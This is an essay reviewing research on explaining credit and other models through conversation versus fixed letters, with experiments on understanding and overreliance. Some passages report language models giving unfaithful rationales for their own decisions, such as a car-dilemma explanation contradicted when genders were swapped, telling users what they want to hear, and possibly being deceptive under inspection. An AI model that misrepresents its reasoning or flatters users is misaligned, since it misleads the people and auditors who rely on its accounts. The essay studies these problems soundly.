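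Suppose a bank uses one agent to collect an applicant's records, another to summarise them, a third to check the bank's lending rules and a fourth to decide. The first agent retrieves the debts of someone else with the same name. The second lists them as the applicant's, and the fourth refuses the loan, giving high debt as its reason. That reason faithfully explains the fourth agent's decision, but it doesn't show that the first agent retrieved the wrong person's debts.

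Small error rates also add up over several steps. If a task has five steps, each step is right 98% of the time and errors are independent, then all five are right about 90% of the time (0.98⁵). The figure could be higher if later agents catch earlier mistakes, or lower if one mistake leads to others. Testing each agent separately would not show which of these happens.

To find the cause of the wrong refusal, a supervisor would need a record of what each agent received, which tools it used and what it passed on. The record would show that the database had returned another person's file. The agents' written reasons deserve less weight, because language models' rationales can leave out what decided a case. The supervisor could also replace the file with the correct one and rerun the later steps to see whether the decision changed. This works like a counterfactual explanation for the whole system,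 though it may take several runs if the agents behave differently each time.

The supervisor also needs to know what the agents were allowed to do and who could have stopped them. Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC framework distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves an action before it happens, from a human "on the loop", who monitors the system and can intervene. If the lending agents process hundreds of applications an hour, one person on the loop may be able to stop the system but is unlikely to notice that a single file belongs to someone else.

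Agents can also take over part of the checking. One system that Zhu and colleagues describe uses a "crew" of agents to manage model risk at financial firms, with roles that mirror the separate teams in a bank that check one another's work. A supervisor would have to ask whether these agents are independent, because the agent that builds a model and the agent that reviews it may overlook the same mistakes if they run on the same language model.

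## The argument for exchange over fixed explanation

A refused applicant, a loan officer and a bank's supervisor need different information, and a first answer may leave each of them with a new question. Some researchers therefore want software to explain models in the way people explain things to one another. *Conversational Explanations* (2025) traces this idea to Miller and to Lombrozo, who both treat explanation as something that happens in conversation. No single source gives the whole argument, but it has four premises:

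1. An explanation is good only relative to what its recipient lacks and wants to do.
2. What the recipient lacks differs between people and changes with each answer.
3. An exchange can find and fill this gap, and a fixed explanation cannot.
4. The losses from moving to an exchange do not outweigh the gain.

If all four are true, organisations should replace their fixed explanations with exchanges. This is a strong conclusion, because a bank could accept much of the argument and still send every refused applicant a letter before answering their questions.

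### Usefulness depends on the reader, but accuracy does not

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, provide a good illustration of the first premise. They built a model that scores applications for a higher credit-card limit, and explained the score of an applicant called Alex in three ways. One was a feature attribution and another was a counterfactual. The third was a set of curves, one per input, showing how his score would change if that input varied and the others stayed the same. They then asked four questions, and no explanation could answer them all:

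| Question | Attribution | Counterfactual | Curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which inputs had the biggest effect on Alex's score of 31? | Yes | No | No |
| Did his current value of an input count for or against him? | Yes | No | No |
| Would a higher value of that input raise his score? | No | No | Yes |
| What could he change to score 50? | No | Yes | Yes |

The best explanation therefore depends on what Alex wants to know, though an explanation's faithfulness to the model is the same for every reader. If a bank gives a false reason for a refusal, the explanation is defective even if the applicant finds it clear and helpful. So an exchange should adapt its choice of facts and its wording to the person asking, but say only what is true.

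A legal notice is a harder case because it has several readers. The applicant reads it first, and her adviser, the bank's supervisor and a judge may read it later. The bank can't know in advance what information each will lack. A defender of the first premise could reply that the notice's quality still depends on who reads it. That seems right, but having several readers favours a fixed text, because people who must settle what the bank told the applicant need to see the same words.

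### What 26 doctors and policy researchers wanted

The main evidence that people's needs outrun a single explanation comes from interviews. Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, spoke for half an hour each to 14 doctors who also do research and 12 policy researchers. The doctors used explanations to understand models that diagnose disease, and the policy researchers used them to understand models for financial decisions such as loan approvals. All 26 had worked with tools like LIME and SHAP, usually by looking at the five to eight inputs that most affected a prediction. They liked getting some insight into complex models, but had many complaints:

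| Complaint about current explanations | Participants (of 26) |
|---|---|
| No conversation is possible | 25 |
| No way to follow up on an explanation | 24 |
| No indication of how accurate an explanation is | 24 |
| No way to ask one's own questions | 23 |
| Too few explanations of how the model treats subgroups | 21 |

The paper gives both 24 and 25 as the number who wanted dialogue. Most likely, 24 brought it up themselves and one of the other two agreed when the interviewers asked directly. The direct question therefore can't explain much of the result.

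It is less clear that participants wanted an exchange. The interviewers asked what a dialogue system should do. The two most common requests, from 24 participants each, were that it save them from learning and writing the commands that generate explanations, and that it describe how accurate its explanations are. A menu with buttons could replace the commands. A fixed report could include accuracy estimates and results for subgroups, if someone worked out how to calculate them. The next most common request, from 23 participants, was for the system to remember the context and allow follow-up questions, which does require an exchange.

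The same is true of the five design principles that Lakkaraju and colleagues draw from the interviews. A system should:

- match a continuing series of requests to suitable explanations;
- give informative answers that fit the context;
- indicate reliably how confident it is in each explanation;
- reduce the work of getting explanations, especially writing code;
- take earlier questions and answers into account.

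The researchers say the first two principles concern the quality of single-round explanations, and the fifth promotes conversations of several rounds.

All the participants already used explanation tools regularly, so they had run into the tools' limits many times. Someone who gets one letter from a bank may have fewer questions, or quite different ones. The participants were also describing a system they wanted but had not tried. One predicted that dialogue would "totally revolutionize" how medical science uses machine learning, which shows enthusiasm but doesn't demonstrate a benefit. The benefits of interactive explanations were still unclear when Bertrand, Viard and colleagues (2023) set out, in *On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI*, to map the findings of 48 studies that had tested them on people. One reason is that researchers often judge such systems by user satisfaction and seldom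 measure understanding, as Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024) note in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*.

The interviews are good evidence that regular users of SHAP and LIME have further questions, but weaker evidence that each answer changes what a person needs next. An imagined conversation in the paper shows how that could happen. A user asks why a model rates 15 women over 65 at high risk of lung cancer, and learns that the main reasons are smoking and living in a large city. She is surprised that the city matters so much. The system then changes that input for each woman and reports that the prediction flips for four of them. The user could hardly have asked about cities before the first answer, but a designer who knew that doctors distrust odd inputs could have included this test from the start.

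### How people explain things to one another

Recorded conversations are more direct evidence of how needs change. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) collected 398 explanation dialogues for *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. The dialogues came from journalists' interviews (118), Supreme Court transcripts (145), question-and-answer sessions on Reddit (50) and conversations with chatbots (85). The researchers labelled what people were doing in each passage, such as asking why, explaining or objecting, and worked out which moves could follow which.

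The resulting protocol usually starts with a question, which the explainer answers or asks to have clarified. The recipient can then accept the answer, ask a follow-up question or object. An objection starts an argument within the explanation, and the explanation can resume once one side has conceded or replied. Dialogues of every type typically contained several questions and explanations.

The researchers tested the protocol with 14 people playing a railway-building board game. Software predicted the opponent's plans from his moves and eye movements, and a hidden person turned the predictions into chat messages from an assistant. In one conversation, the assistant said that the opponent would extend a route to Kansas City. The player asked whether the opponent was going to Pittsburgh, then rejected the answer and insisted that he was heading for El Paso. The assistant agreed, because the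 opponent was now looking at El Paso. Of the 101 dialogues, 96 fitted the protocol.

That fit results partly from the test's design, because the hidden person followed the protocol and ended any dialogue in which the player made a move the protocol didn't allow. The test also didn't measure whether the explanations helped anyone understand the predictions or win the game.

The choice of conversations limits what they show about the second premise. Journalists and judges ask follow-up questions as part of their job, so their transcripts can't show how often an ordinary recipient needs a second answer. The chatbot conversations contained hardly any arguments, perhaps because people are less inclined to argue with software, or because the chatbots of the time were too limited to make arguing worthwhile. Most types of dialogue were most likely to end with an explanation, so a conversation can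 stop without any sign that the recipient has understood. The philosopher Walton's earlier model of explanation includes a separate stage in which the two sides check for understanding, but Madumal and colleagues did not find one in their data.

Mathur and Desai (2026), in *Explanations as Dialogues*, argue that in conversation the unit of explanation is the whole sequence of turns. They imagine a student who gets the same kind of algebra problem wrong three times and receives the same correct explanation each time. She is misreading which term to isolate first, and a human tutor would notice the pattern and try something else. The scenario is an illustration, not a finding, but it makes it plausible that an explanation can fail because of what came before it.

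### Which gaps a fixed explanation can fill

A fixed explanation can still differ from person to person. A program can fill in a letter with each refused applicant's figures, the main reasons for the refusal, a change that would reverse it and a way to dispute mistakes. Such a letter would answer many questions before anyone asked them. Even the first draft of Liao, Gruen and Miller's question bank covered 73% of the user questions that designers reported. The third premise is therefore too strong where needs are routine.

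A fixed explanation fails when what the recipient needs to be told depends on something only the recipient knows. For example, a bank writing a refusal letter cannot tell from its records that the applicant could earn £5,000 more but not £15,000, or that by "why was I refused?" she means "why was I refused when my colleague was approved?" Improving the letter would not solve this, because the information has to come from her. The bank could ask her on a form before writing the letter, but that would be a short exchange.

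Objections are similar. If she replies that the debt in the letter is out of date, the bank needs to respond to her evidence. The bank can invite objections in the letter, but it can only answer them after she replies.

### When people don't know what to ask

Being able to ask questions doesn't help someone who doesn't realise she needs to. Xuan and colleagues interviewed nine people who had applied for credit cards and had no training in machine learning. The interviewees studied Alex's three explanations one at a time and tried to answer the four questions from each. They generally read correctly what an explanation showed. When it didn't contain the answer, they rarely noticed, and worked one out from their own assumptions:

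- Four used the sign and size of an input's attribution to decide whether raising that input would help. The earlier example of f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)² shows why that can fail.
- Seven thought that the inputs in the counterfactual must have been the most important ones for the original score.
- All nine judged the importance of inputs from the shape of the curves, which don't show it.

The researchers then showed the interviewees all three explanations at once. Together, the explanations contained every answer, but the interviewees often stuck to the one they found most intuitive and used the others to confirm what they already thought.

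Finally, the interviewees used a conversational explanation system that answered each question with a suitable explanation. This made the right information easier to get, but often left the original mistake in place. One person still believed that the inputs in the counterfactual were the important ones after reading an attribution that ranked them. The system had answered her question without correcting the false belief behind it. Nine interviewees are too few to show how common this is, but the study shows that an exchange can fail in the way that the third premise rules out for exchanges in general.

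Xuan and colleagues built a system that compares each question with the explanation on the screen. If that explanation can't answer the question, the system shows why before offering one that can. In an experiment with 316 people, this raised the share of unanswerable questions that people recognised as such from 28.7% to 65.7% for attributions and from 16.4% to 60.6% for curves.

The new system still responds only when a user asks a question. Participants who used a chatbot in the experiment had to ask at least ten questions in total, and they averaged between 11 and 12. They may have asked so few because the task was artificial, but the result gives little reason to expect many questions from people who don't have to ask any.

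### A model that keeps track of what its user understands

An explainer that took the initiative might solve this problem. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes a conversation in which a language model helps a user understand the model. "Agentic" here means that the model doesn't wait for the user to ask the right question. Over several turns, it builds up a picture of what the user knows and misunderstands, and uses this to decide what to explain next. The user also develops a better picture of the model.

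The model's picture of the user can be as simple as a single fact, such as that she has never heard of gravitational waves, or it can be an organised record of what she has understood so far. Kim and colleagues argue that without such a picture, a model can meet her needs only by luck or by giving very long answers. They imagine a chess program that plays better than any human. It finds out that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions, and designs puzzles to teach him a new concept at his level.

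The refused applicant, for example, might read that her length of time at her current address counted against her and ask such a system how soon she could reapply if she stayed there. The system infers that she took the negative attribution to mean her stay had been too short. It runs the model with longer periods, finds that her score would not rise, and tells her so, so that she does not wait two years expecting a better score.

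Kim and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, offer hypothetical examples of this kind, not a tested system. They also acknowledge that models have no access to the causes of their own behavior, so a cooperative model can still give a wrong account of itself. A credit-scoring model can't converse, so a separate language model would have to explain it using results calculated from the scoring model.

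The system's picture of the user could also be wrong. If it wrongly classed the applicant who works in banking as a novice, it might leave out the figures she would use to contest the decision. Kim and colleagues warn that a model's picture of its user can affect its behaviour in subtle and unwanted ways. They also think conversation may miss important behaviour, and they recommend inspecting a model's workings directly for high-stakes safety checks, especially if the model might be deceptive. A bank's supervisor therefore has good reason not to rely on a conversation with the bank's system, however well it adapts to her.

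### What fixed records are for

A fixed explanation gives everyone the same starting point. Two applicants with identical records would both get a letter saying that paying off £8,000 would have got them the loan. In an exchange, one might learn this by asking what she could change, while the other might ask only whether the decision was final. People who are confident, fluent or well advised will tend to get more out of an exchange, and they may need it least.

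An invented example shows how much this matters for the fourth premise. Suppose a letter meets the needs of 800 out of 1,000 refused applicants, and replacing it with an exchange would help 150 of the other 200. The exchange would do more good than harm only if fewer than 150 of the first 800, or about 19%, failed to ask for something the letter would have told them. If a quarter failed to ask, 200 people would lose out and 150 would gain. This calculation treats every gain and loss as equal, but missing an appeal deadline could harm someone far more than a vague answer would.

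A record also lets people hold the organisation to what it said, which an unrecorded conversation does not. The applicant can show the letter to an adviser months later, and the bank can't claim to have given a different reason. A supervisor can collect 500 letters and check whether the reasons match the model.

Exchanges have other drawbacks. Bertrand and colleagues found conflicting results on whether interactive explanations increase mental effort and overconfidence. A broker or fraudster could also use unlimited questions to map the model's approval boundary much faster than they could from a letter with one or two counterfactuals.

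### Reproducing and comparing answers

In an exchange, the user's questions become part of the explanation. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to reproduce results and run controlled comparisons. Zhu and colleagues raise the same objection to their proposal, because what a person comes to believe depends on how the conversation went. If a user could choose among ten questions at each of five turns, 100,000 different conversations would be possible, even if the wording of each question were fixed. An auditor could read a whole letter template but only a sample of the conversations.

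Explanations can vary for three reasons that are easy to confuse. The explanation method may give different results each time it runs, as Lakkaraju and colleagues point out about current tools. The language model may interpret the same question differently or word the answer differently. Two users may also ask different questions. If one applicant hears that debt was the main reason and another with the same figures hears that it was income, any of these could be responsible.

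Good design can reduce the first two. In the system built by Xuan and colleagues, a language model interprets each question and selects an explanation method, but ordinary code runs the method and produces the figures, so the language model doesn't make them up. It can still pick the wrong method or describe the result badly. If the bank also fixes the model version and any random settings, the same request about the same applicant should return the same figures, whatever she asked beforehand.

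A bank could deal with much of the remaining problem by logging every conversation. The log would show what the system told the applicant, and an auditor could ask the system the same questions again. To compare applicants, the auditor could ask a standard set of questions about each one instead of relying on the questions each applicant happened to ask. Setting this up takes some effort, and few deployed agentic systems keep detailed logs of their reasoning and intermediate steps, according to Zhu and colleagues. A log might also contain things the applicant wouldn't want the bank to keep, such as a remark about an illness.

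A log also doesn't show that an explanation was true. Mathur and Desai imagine a travel assistant that recommends a destination and, when the user asks why, mentions that he is travelling with a child and likes the outdoors. He did say so, but he can't tell whether those remarks affected the recommendation or the assistant chose them afterwards to justify it. A log would confirm that he made the remarks and make the reason look better supported than it is. Longer conversations give a system more material for such justifications, so an auditor would still need to test the model itself.

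### A fixed statement with questions afterwards

Kim and colleagues suggest ending each conversation with a summary report, like the notes of a meeting. People could check their understanding against it and share it with others. The applicant would then have something shorter than a log to show her adviser. But the report's contents would depend on what each person asked, so it wouldn't help someone who had asked nothing useful.

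Putting the fixed part first avoids this. The bank would give every refused applicant a core statement of the decision, the figures it used, the main reasons, a feasible change if there is one, and how to contest the refusal. Applicants could then ask questions about it. *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (2023) studied conversations about static explanations, and *Conversational Explanations* presented a system for holding them. The 800 applicants whom the letter already served would still get everything it gave them, so the bank would only have to judge whether the benefits of the exchange justified the extra resources it required.

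The core statement also gives auditors and courts a common text, while the questions deal with what only the applicant knows. This combination doesn't fully help people who misread an explanation and ask nothing. The statement could warn against the most common mistakes, such as taking a negative attribution to mean "increase this". A short question to the applicant, such as what she plans to do next, might reveal other mistakes.

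The bank would also have to decide what happens if the chatbot contradicts the letter. Suppose the letter gives debt as the main reason, and the chatbot later tells the applicant it was income. If the bank could disown the chatbot's answer, she couldn't safely rely on anything it told her. If the answer replaced the letter without notice, the letter would no longer be a reliable record. The bank could instead investigate the contradiction, send her a dated correction and keep both versions. It should then check whether other applicants received the same wrong answer.

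## What experiments on conversational explanation found

Experiments suggest that conversation helps people find facts about a model and may help them predict what the model will do. The experiments haven't shown that it helps people decide when to overrule the model. In an experiment on loan decisions, people who could question a language model gave up correct answers more often than any other group.

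### How TalkToModel answers a question

*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) presents a conversational system for explaining models that make predictions from tables of data. Two of the system's designers, Slack and Lakkaraju, also worked on the interviews in which doctors and policy researchers asked for dialogue.

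Suppose a loan officer asks, "What would happen to applicants over 30 if their income were £5,000 higher?" The system answers in four steps:

1. A language model translates the question into a small query language with about two dozen operations. Here the query would keep the applicants over 30, add £5,000 to their incomes and ask for predictions.
2. Ordinary code runs the query on the data and the model.
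3. If the question calls for a feature attribution, the system calculates several and picks the one that scores as most faithful.
4. The system puts the results into a prewritten template, for example giving the share of these applicants whom the model would approve before and after the change.

The query language includes only the columns and values in the user's data, so each new dataset needs its own trained translator. The system creates the training material by filling question templates with column names and values, typically producing 20,000 to 40,000 questions with translations. Other operations look up what the user asked before, so the officer could then ask, "And what do you predict for the men among them?"

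As the translator writes a query, the software blocks anything the query language doesn't allow, so the query will always run, but it may not match what the user meant. When Slack and colleagues tested the best translator on reworded questions, it produced exactly the right query for 76.8% of questions about diabetes and 63.5% of those about credit. For credit questions that combined operations in ways it hadn't seen in training, it did so 44.6% of the time. They used T5, a small language model by current standards, so a system built today would probably make far fewer mistakes. But any mistranslation can give the user a correct answer to a question they didn't ask. The templates give users some protection against this because they restate the query, for instance by beginning "On data with age greater than 30".

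To choose between attributions, the system adds small random changes to the inputs that each one ranks highest and measures how far the prediction moves:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \big| f(x) - f(x + \epsilon_n \odot m_k) \big|$$

Here $m_k$ selects the top $k$ inputs, $\epsilon_n$ is random noise, $N$ is 10,000, and $K$ is half the number of inputs, rounded down. For a loan model with four inputs, $K$ is 2. Suppose noise in debt alone changes the model's output by 0.08 on average, and noise in both debt and income changes it by 0.11. An attribution that ranks debt first and income second then scores 0.19. If noise in account age alone changes the output by 0.01, and noise in both account age and debt changes it by 0.08, an attribution that ranks account age first and debt second scores 0.09. The system would show the officer the first attribution because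 it scored higher.

This saves users from choosing between conflicting methods, but the measure uses only the ranking of the inputs, so an attribution with the wrong signs can get a perfect score. It also tests only small changes, which would hardly move the output at the flat peak of the earlier one-input model. The "most faithful" attribution is therefore the one that best ranks the inputs by how much small changes to them affect this prediction, which may not be what the user wanted to know.

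### Finding facts about a model

Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a popular point-and-click dashboard. They recruited 45 healthcare workers, nearly all with no experience of machine learning, and 13 machine-learning professionals. Each person used each tool to answer five multiple-choice questions about a diabetes model. One question was how many people the model wrongly predicted not to have diabetes. Participants could also choose "could not determine".

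| | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare workers: questions completed | 74.7% | 86.2% |
| Healthcare workers: accuracy on completed questions | 66.1% | 91.8% |
| Professionals: questions completed | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Professionals: accuracy on completed questions | 62.5% | 100% |

The healthcare workers answered about 79% of the questions correctly with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard, counting unanswered questions as failures. They took a median of 76 seconds per question with TalkToModel and 159 with the dashboard.

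Nearly half of the mistakes on the dashboard were on two questions about the most important inputs for a single prediction. To answer them, dashboard users had to open the right tab, select the right patient and rank the inputs. TalkToModel users could just ask, so much of the benefit came from not having to search.

Participants in the experiment had to find facts about a model, but they didn't have to make decisions about patients. The researchers also supplied the questions, so participants didn't need to work out what to ask. A nurse who quickly learns that glucose mattered most to a prediction still has to judge whether the prediction is right. Despite their perfect scores, only 7 of the 13 professionals said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel than the dashboard in future, and one would almost always rather look at the data than get an answer within seconds.

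### Predicting what a model will do

Mindlin and colleagues tested whether people had learned how a model behaves. Participants first guessed whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. They then studied the model's predictions for similar people, along with explanations. Finally, they went back to the original cases and predicted the model's answers without any help. One group read all the explanations in a report, while the other got the same explanations by clicking questions in a chat window.

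The group that chose questions predicted the model's behavior better (p = 0.004). The reported test statistic implies that a randomly chosen member of this group would outscore a randomly chosen reader of the report about 65% of the time. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how well they thought they understood the model or how confident they were in their predictions, so asking participants to rate themselves would not have revealed the benefit.

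Compared with the participants who improved least, those who improved most more often asked what would happen if one input changed and the rest stayed the same. Yet both groups rated this type of explanation as the least useful. Each group had only 15 people, and more motivated people may simply have asked more questions.

The main result calls for caution for two reasons. First, Mindlin and colleagues analyzed only 107 of the 200 people they recruited. They excluded, among others, anyone who justified their final answers with "Work Life Balance", a made-up input that had no effect on the model. Because the explanations always listed this input as the least important, the rule removed people who had learned little from them. If it removed more people from one group than from the other, it would have distorted the comparison. Second, the conversation was very limited, since users could only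 click on preset questions. They may have learned more because they chose what to read, or just because they read it in smaller pieces.

*Conversational Explanations* reports an experiment on whether asking free-form questions helps people use explanations. Sixty people tried to pick the most accurate of three image classifiers from explanations alone. One group then discussed the explanations with a chatbot trained for the purpose, another used a general chatbot, and a third spent 15 minutes rereading them, before all three groups chose again. Averaged over four explanation methods, the share of correct choices rose from 46% to 67% with the trained chatbot, from 46% to 54% with the general one and from 45% to 47% with rereading.

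These differences are large, but only five people saw each method in each group. After talking to the trained chatbot, people also trusted the explanations more, whichever method they saw. For one method, this greater trust had little to support it, because people still picked the best classifier only 44% of the time, when guessing would have given 33%.

### Deciding whether to follow a model

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether conversation improves decisions. The 306 participants judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. For each applicant, they gave an answer, saw a prediction from a model that was right 70% of the time, and could then change their answer.

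One group saw only the prediction. Another also had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including SHAP and counterfactuals. A third got the same explanations through a scripted conversation with buttons and menus. For a fourth, the script also reminded them which inputs they had relied on for their first answer and compared those inputs with the explanations. The last group could type any question to a GPT-4 agent that ran the explanation methods and described the results.

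He and colleagues measured overreliance by looking at cases where someone's first answer was right and the model was wrong. Relative self-reliance is the share of these cases in which the person kept the right answer:

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{correct first answers kept against wrong advice}}{\text{all correct first answers that met wrong advice}}$$

Relative AI reliance is the matching measure for cases where the person was initially wrong and the model was right. It is the share of those cases in which the person switched to the model's answer.

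| Condition | Final accuracy | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Average session (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 22 |
| Dashboard | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 34 |
| Scripted conversation | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 52 |
| Scripted conversation with reminders | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 45 |
| Language-model agent | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 62 |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.059). With explanations, people accepted more of the model's good advice but also more of its bad advice. Suppose that in 100 decisions, people start with a wrong answer and get good advice 20 times, and start with a right answer and get bad advice 10 times. At the rates in the table, those who saw only the prediction would correct 7 mistakes and give up about 4 right answers. Those with the agent would correct nearly 10 mistakes but give up nearly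 9 right answers, a net gain of about one right answer.

Adding a dashboard without conversation caused the largest fall in self-reliance, from 0.57 to 0.29. Self-reliance was significantly lower in all four groups given explanations than in the group given none. Among those four, only the dashboard and agent groups differed significantly from each other. That difference needs replicating because He and colleagues added the agent as a follow-up that their preregistration didn't cover. Each participant saw only about three wrong predictions, so individual scores are very rough.

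People who used the agent took 40 minutes longer on average than people who saw only the prediction, or about four minutes more per loan. They probably spent some of that time waiting for the agent, which made about 13 language-model calls per applicant. A loan officer with dozens of applications a day would need a clear benefit to justify the delay, and the experiment showed no clear improvement in accuracy.

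He and colleagues write in their abstract that conversation can give users a better understanding of the system than the dashboard does. But when they tested this, ratings of understanding did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the two scripted conversations. On the one objective measure, the agent's users did significantly worse than everyone else who received explanations. That measure is questionable, because it compared the three inputs that people said had influenced their own decisions with the inputs that SHAP ranked highest, so someone who understood the model but sensibly disagreed with it would have scored low.

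The researchers suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people believe they understand something better than they do. In an exploratory analysis, participants who reported greater understanding and trust tended to overrely more, which is consistent with such an illusion but doesn't establish it.

People may also have given way because the model was more accurate than the average participant. It was right 70% of the time, and no group averaged more than 67%, so anyone who always followed it would have beaten every group's average. For people who can't tell good advice from bad, deferring to a more accurate model is reasonable. But a bank that pays loan officers to catch the model's mistakes gains nothing from officers who always defer. The participants were members of the public, and experienced loan officers might have defended their correct answers better.

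### Why people prefer written explanations

Conversational systems that use a language model usually answer in prose, which people tend to like. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) showed 166 online shoppers six product reviews that an AI system had classified as real or fake. Each review came with a written narrative and a copy in which colours marked the words that had most influenced a classifier. In one narrative, shoppers read that the reviewer had described the same product as both a Christmas gift for a daughter and a birthday gift for a son.

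People preferred the narratives to highlighting on all six ratings, including trust, ease of understanding and help with decisions. On a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (narrative much better), the averages ranged from 0.83 for mental effort to 1.33 for satisfaction. Five of the six ratings were so closely correlated that they may mostly reflect a single overall preference.

The preference for narratives is understandable, because coloured words alone don't explain why they matter. But Naveed and colleagues didn't test whether the narratives were faithful or helped people make better decisions. They told ChatGPT to write convincing and trustworthy narratives based on clues that ten interviewees used to spot fake reviews. A different model produced the highlighting. ChatGPT had classified every review in the study correctly, so participants never saw a persuasive narrative for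 a wrong answer.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of both right and wrong predictions. Its 320 participants predicted people's incomes or whether students would pass a course. They saw predictions from GPT-4o, which was right about 67% to 76% of the time, either alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive narrative. The narratives made no significant difference to participants' accuracy (p = 0.44). Participants who saw them followed the model more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, even though they learned the correct answer after every decision.

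*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a slightly more favourable result. People followed 74.6% of the correct advice when it came with written explanations, compared with 69.9% when it did not. They overrode 37.7% of the wrong advice with explanations and 40.0% without them, which is not a significant difference. An explanation can therefore improve decisions overall, if the advice is usually right, without making people better at recognising bad advice.

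### Whether a model's account of itself is true

TalkToModel uses a language model only to translate questions, and gets its figures by running the model being explained. In the two experiments with narratives, a language model both made the predictions and gave the reasons for them, so those reasons may be persuasive but untrue.

*From Plausible to Actionable* gives three reasons to doubt a language model's explanations of its own decisions. The model probably doesn't examine its own workings when it generates an explanation. Asking for an explanation can also change the decision, so the explained answer may differ from the one the model would otherwise have given. Finally, models tend to produce answers that users want to hear, which matters more in a conversation because users' questions reveal which answers they want.

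In the tests by Mayne and colleagues described earlier, explanations helped on average, but some misled every observer. These made up about 15% of explanations from the smallest models and between about 6% and 9% from leading ones. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It let the car continue, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. But when the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

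In tests on predicting income, explanations were about 1.4 times as likely to mislead every observer when the person's education differed between the two cases. Differences in sex, race or age had no such effect. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the misleading explanations come mostly from models having trouble describing how they use the most relevant inputs, rather than from hiding social bias. This doesn't rule out hidden bias in lending, where Arcuschin and colleagues found rationales that left out an applicant's religion.

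The problem remains when people read a model's step-by-step reasoning instead of its final explanation. Mayne and colleagues reached the same overall conclusion when they tested this reasoning. They also point out that many older tests check for obvious errors that disappear as models improve, so a good result may mean only that the test has become too easy. In its 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic acknowledged that it had no viable dedicated test of whether the model's reasoning was faithful. Studies from the same year had conflicting results on whether larger models are more faithful.

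The observers in these tests were also language models, which may detect clues that a loan officer would miss. The results still suggest that when an officer asks whether a different occupation would have changed a decision, a system that reruns the application with that change can answer far more reliably than one that asks the language model to predict its own decision.

### When people can catch a model's mistakes

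Understanding a model helps people predict its output, but to overrule it they usually need to have information the model lacks or to recognise that it has learned something false. An accurate explanation of a bad loan decision describes how the model reached it, so someone with no independent knowledge of lending may find the explanation reasonable.

People did better when they could compare a model with what they already knew. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, trained a model of bicycle rentals on too little data so that it would make visible mistakes, such as predicting more rentals in high winds. Participants could see a curve for each input. They practised on 16 cases, learning the true number of rentals each time, and then made predictions for new cases. Their average error was 99 rentals and the model's was 121. Practice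 alone might explain their lower error, since every participant got both the curves and the feedback.

The experiment also compared two kinds of help. Some of the 42 participants could question a language model during practice, while the others were given written questions and answers based on what people had commonly asked in earlier trials.

| Measure | Chatbot | Written questions and answers |
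|---|---|---|
| Average prediction error (rentals) | 100.7 | 97.9 |
| Correct answers about how the model works | 50% | 47% |
| Correct answers about where the model goes wrong | 34% | 31% |

None of these differences was significant. Kruschel and colleagues don't expect a much larger sample to change the result substantially, because the observed effect was small. But with so few people, the true effect could be considerably larger than the one they observed. Participants also made only modest use of the available help, which limits the effect any chatbot could have had.

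This result may be less favourable than the others partly because the chatbot was compared with a better alternative. TalkToModel was compared with a dashboard that people had to search, and Mindlin and colleagues' chat window with a report that gave every explanation at once. Here the alternative was fixed text that answered the questions people were likely to ask. A bank considering a chatbot should therefore compare it with the best letter the bank can write, rather than its current letter.

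### Designs that have reduced overreliance

*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides attempts to reduce overreliance into two groups. Some make people consider the evidence for themselves, and others help them learn how reliable the system is.

He and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which "cognitive forcing", or making people think before they accept advice, reduced overreliance. According to *Is That Clear?* (2026), people tend to rate such interventions less favourably. A company that chose its explanation tool by user satisfaction might therefore reject a design that reduces overreliance. The paper also lists experiments in which people relied less on wrong advice when checking it was more worthwhile, and rejected more of a language model's wrong answers when it gave sources. In another, people became better at spotting flawed claims when the model asked questions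 that made them reason.

In an experiment by Chiang and Yin, a tutorial on a system's limitations reduced overreliance. Marusich and colleagues describe a comparison by Bo and colleagues in which a permanent disclaimer tended to help people rely on a language model appropriately. Other interventions reduced overreliance but slowed decisions. Language models that express uncertainty in the first person also make people rely on them less.

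Less reliance isn't always an improvement. Suppose a model is right about 90 of 100 loans, and a general warning leads staff to reverse a tenth of its correct recommendations and a tenth of its wrong ones. They would fix one mistake and make nine new ones. The more promising designs help people tell good advice from bad, as the sources and the reasoning questions did.

It is less clear how to build these designs into a conversation about a model. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) notes that most research on AI-assisted decisions concerns a single piece of advice. It cites evidence that longer exchanges can help people rely on advice more appropriately than fixed explanations do, but can also cause overreliance when the AI is wrong. He and colleagues added reminders to their scripted conversation to encourage critical thought, but these made no significant difference. All their participants had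 also committed to an answer before seeing the model's prediction, and this was not enough to prevent overreliance.

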